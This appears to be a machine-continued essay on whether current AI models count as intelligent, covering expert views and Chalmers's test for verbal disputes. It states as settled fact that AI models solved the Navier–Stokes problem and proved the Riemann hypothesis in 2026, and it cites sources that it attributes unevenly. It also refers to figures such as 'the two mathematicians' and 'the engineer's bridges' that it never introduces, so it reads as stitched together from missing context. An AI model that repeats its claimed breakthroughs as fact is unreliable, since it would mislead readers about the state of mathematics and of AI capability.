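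Apart from their arguments about words, Quattrociocchi and colleagues said in early 2026 that models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning and relied on people to set up and correct their work. The second claim is much less plausible now, since the Riemann proof runs to millions of lines. They also cited an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That would be a surprisingly small effect if companies could already replace most of their staff with machines, but it is weak evidence about intelligence, because humans were intelligent for most of their history without noticeable productivity growth.

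### What the proofs did to the debate

By late September 2026, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the models took 88 hours to solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. These results should count as revolutionary discoveries in mathematics if anything does, and by Chen and colleagues' reckoning, reasonable people should then have stopped arguing.

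Mukunda reported the Navier–Stokes result in a column arguing that AI developers misunderstand intelligence. The next day, the magazine Undark published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts, who disagreed about whether current systems are intelligent at all. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the interviews.

The linguist Emily Bender was the most sceptical. She said when we read coherent text, we automatically assume that somebody's thoughts produced it, so we supply the meaning of a chatbot's answers ourselves. Melanie Mitchell imagined asking ChatGPT how to mend a dishwasher and being told to press the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look at the machine and probably work out which one to press, but she wasn't sure the model could follow its own advice. Anima Anandkumar, who helped build an AI weather forecaster, defined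 intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings. AI systems already do both, so she saw no reason to deny that they are intelligent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that any single ability called intelligence exists.

These interviews appeared before the Riemann proof, so they can't show how it affected anyone's opinion. The proof does bear on Bender's argument, because people can barely read it and a program checked it, so readers can hardly have supplied the meaning that makes it succeed. But Bender could accept this and still deny that the symbols mean anything to Claude. The proof has no bearing on Mitchell's dishwasher example, and Anandkumar had reached her view without it.

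A defender of the comment might say that the remaining doubters are unreasonable, or that two proofs don't amount to the third level. The second reply has some merit, because Chen and colleagues asked for breadth as well as depth, and these results add depth in a field where the models were already strong. But even a revolutionary discovery in another field, such as chemistry, probably wouldn't change the minds of people whose doubts are about meaning or about how the system works. The forecast seems to have failed because Chen and colleagues expected enough evidence of ability to end a debate that is also about these other questions.

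### A word of praise

Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane, who thinks the debate rests on a mistake about what sort of word "intelligent" is. Crane compares it with "moral" and "rational", which we use to evaluate what people do. Someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking. Somebody who is bad at mathematics may have a sharp insight into other people, and we rightly call that intelligent too. In Crane's view, scientists can investigate particular mental capacities, but they won't find a hidden nature that all intelligent performances share.

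If he is right, gold is a misleading comparison for both Feser and his opponents. Gold had a hidden nature that chemists and physicists discovered. Nobody expects a similar discovery about good manners, yet people can still recognise very good and very bad manners.

Crane thinks that only something with a mind can think, that a mind needs a single point of view, and that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once doesn't have one. So he doesn't conclude from Claude's good performance that it is intelligent. His argument seems weak as it stands, because each conversation has its own record of what was said, and someone who believed the model had a point of view could locate it in a single conversation.

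Crane also infers too much from the lack of a single scale of intelligence. He denies that one could rank people, machines and animals from a bacterium at the bottom to the philosopher David Chalmers at the top, and concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence. But some comparisons don't need a scale. A machine much better than every person at every mental task would outrank us however the tasks were weighted, as GPT-5 outranked GPT-4 in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas. Crane's point applies to mixed cases, such as a model that proves famous theorems but can't cope with a dishwasher.

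Gopnik reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She says that some human abilities interfere with each other, such as pursuing a definite result and exploring something with no obvious use, as a small child may do by spending hours dropping things to see what happens. Her claim is about how minds work, so evidence could count against it. People who do well on one psychological test tend to do well on others, which is some evidence that abilities go together, but these tests seldom reward that kind of exploration.

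Bender also objects to the term "artificial intelligence", arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and match photographs of faces. She thinks the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly, when these are separate systems built for different purposes. She adds that attempts to define the term tend to fall back on human intelligence, a concept she calls ill-defined and traces to race science and the idea that one number can represent a person's mental abilities.

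This is a good reason to distrust sentences that begin "AI can now...", but it matters less to the two mathematicians, who are arguing only about Claude. A single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems, so its range of abilities doesn't come from grouping different systems under the label "artificial intelligence".

### Arguing without the word

In his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers proposed a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about a word. The parties stop using the word and look for any part of the original dispute on which they still disagree. If they find none, they were arguing only about the word. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps to the opposite side of the trunk. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about where both are at every moment,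 so without the word "round" they have nothing left to argue about.

The parties to this debate would have to give up "AGI", "thinking" and "cognitive" as well as "intelligence", or the same dispute would recur over those words. The table lists some of the questions they would still have to decide.

| Question | Kind | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models do as well on tasks unlike any in their training? | Fact | New tests, such as the engineer's bridges |
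| Could a model work out which red button to press? | Fact | Giving it a camera and a dishwasher |
| Did Claude mostly recombine known techniques in its proof? | Fact | Studying the proof and the model's internal activity |
| Do different abilities improve together in machines? | Fact | Scores from many models on varied tests |
| How much breadth and depth is enough? | Usage | Deciding what the word is for |
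| Must the system have a body or set its own goals? | Usage | Deciding what the word is for |
| Does needing more practice count against it? | Usage | Deciding what the word is for |
| Do the symbols mean anything to the model? | Disputed | An explanation of how anything comes to have meaning |

A single topic can raise both kinds of question. Chen and colleagues agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that the language models of early 2026 didn't form goals of their own. They disagree about whether this disqualifies the models, and no experiment on a model will settle that. Another philosopher, Will Conner, complained on Daily Nous that the example of the Oracle is no real argument on this point. He is right, but it is hard to see what an argument could appeal to except how people use the word "intelligence" or what they need it for.

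The last row doesn't fit neatly into either category. Without the word "intelligence", Feser can still say that Claude responds to the shapes of symbols and not to what they stand for. Researchers can test one version of this claim by probing the model and erasing information from it, as they did with subject-verb agreement. Feser's claim is factual if he accepts such results as relevant. If he holds that no result could be relevant, his claim still isn't about English usage, because he believes he has described the nature of minds. Chalmers allows for disputes like this, which the parties can't restate in simpler terms.

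Nobody is close to settling whether human-level machine intelligence is already here. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, complains that the experts in Undark mostly treat human and machine intelligence as fundamentally different without explaining the difference. For instance, Bender says people attach meaning to words, but Downes suspects nobody knows how they do it. He thinks the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same, but he doesn't explain how people attach meaning to words either.

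The two mathematicians may have less to disagree about than they expected. She says that Claude solved a problem that no person had solved. He agrees, and adds that it used partly improvised methods and a strict checker that rejected the failures. She could agree with that too. Until someone learns more about what happened inside the model, they may have nothing left to disagree about in the proof.

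How people use a word can still have practical consequences. If a contract pays out when a company achieves AGI, lawyers will have to decide what the term covers. Salvaggio worries that words like "intelligence" and "knowing" lead people to trust machines with decisions that call for judgement. Researchers could test this by describing the same system to two groups of people, calling it an AGI to only one group, and asking both what they would let it decide.
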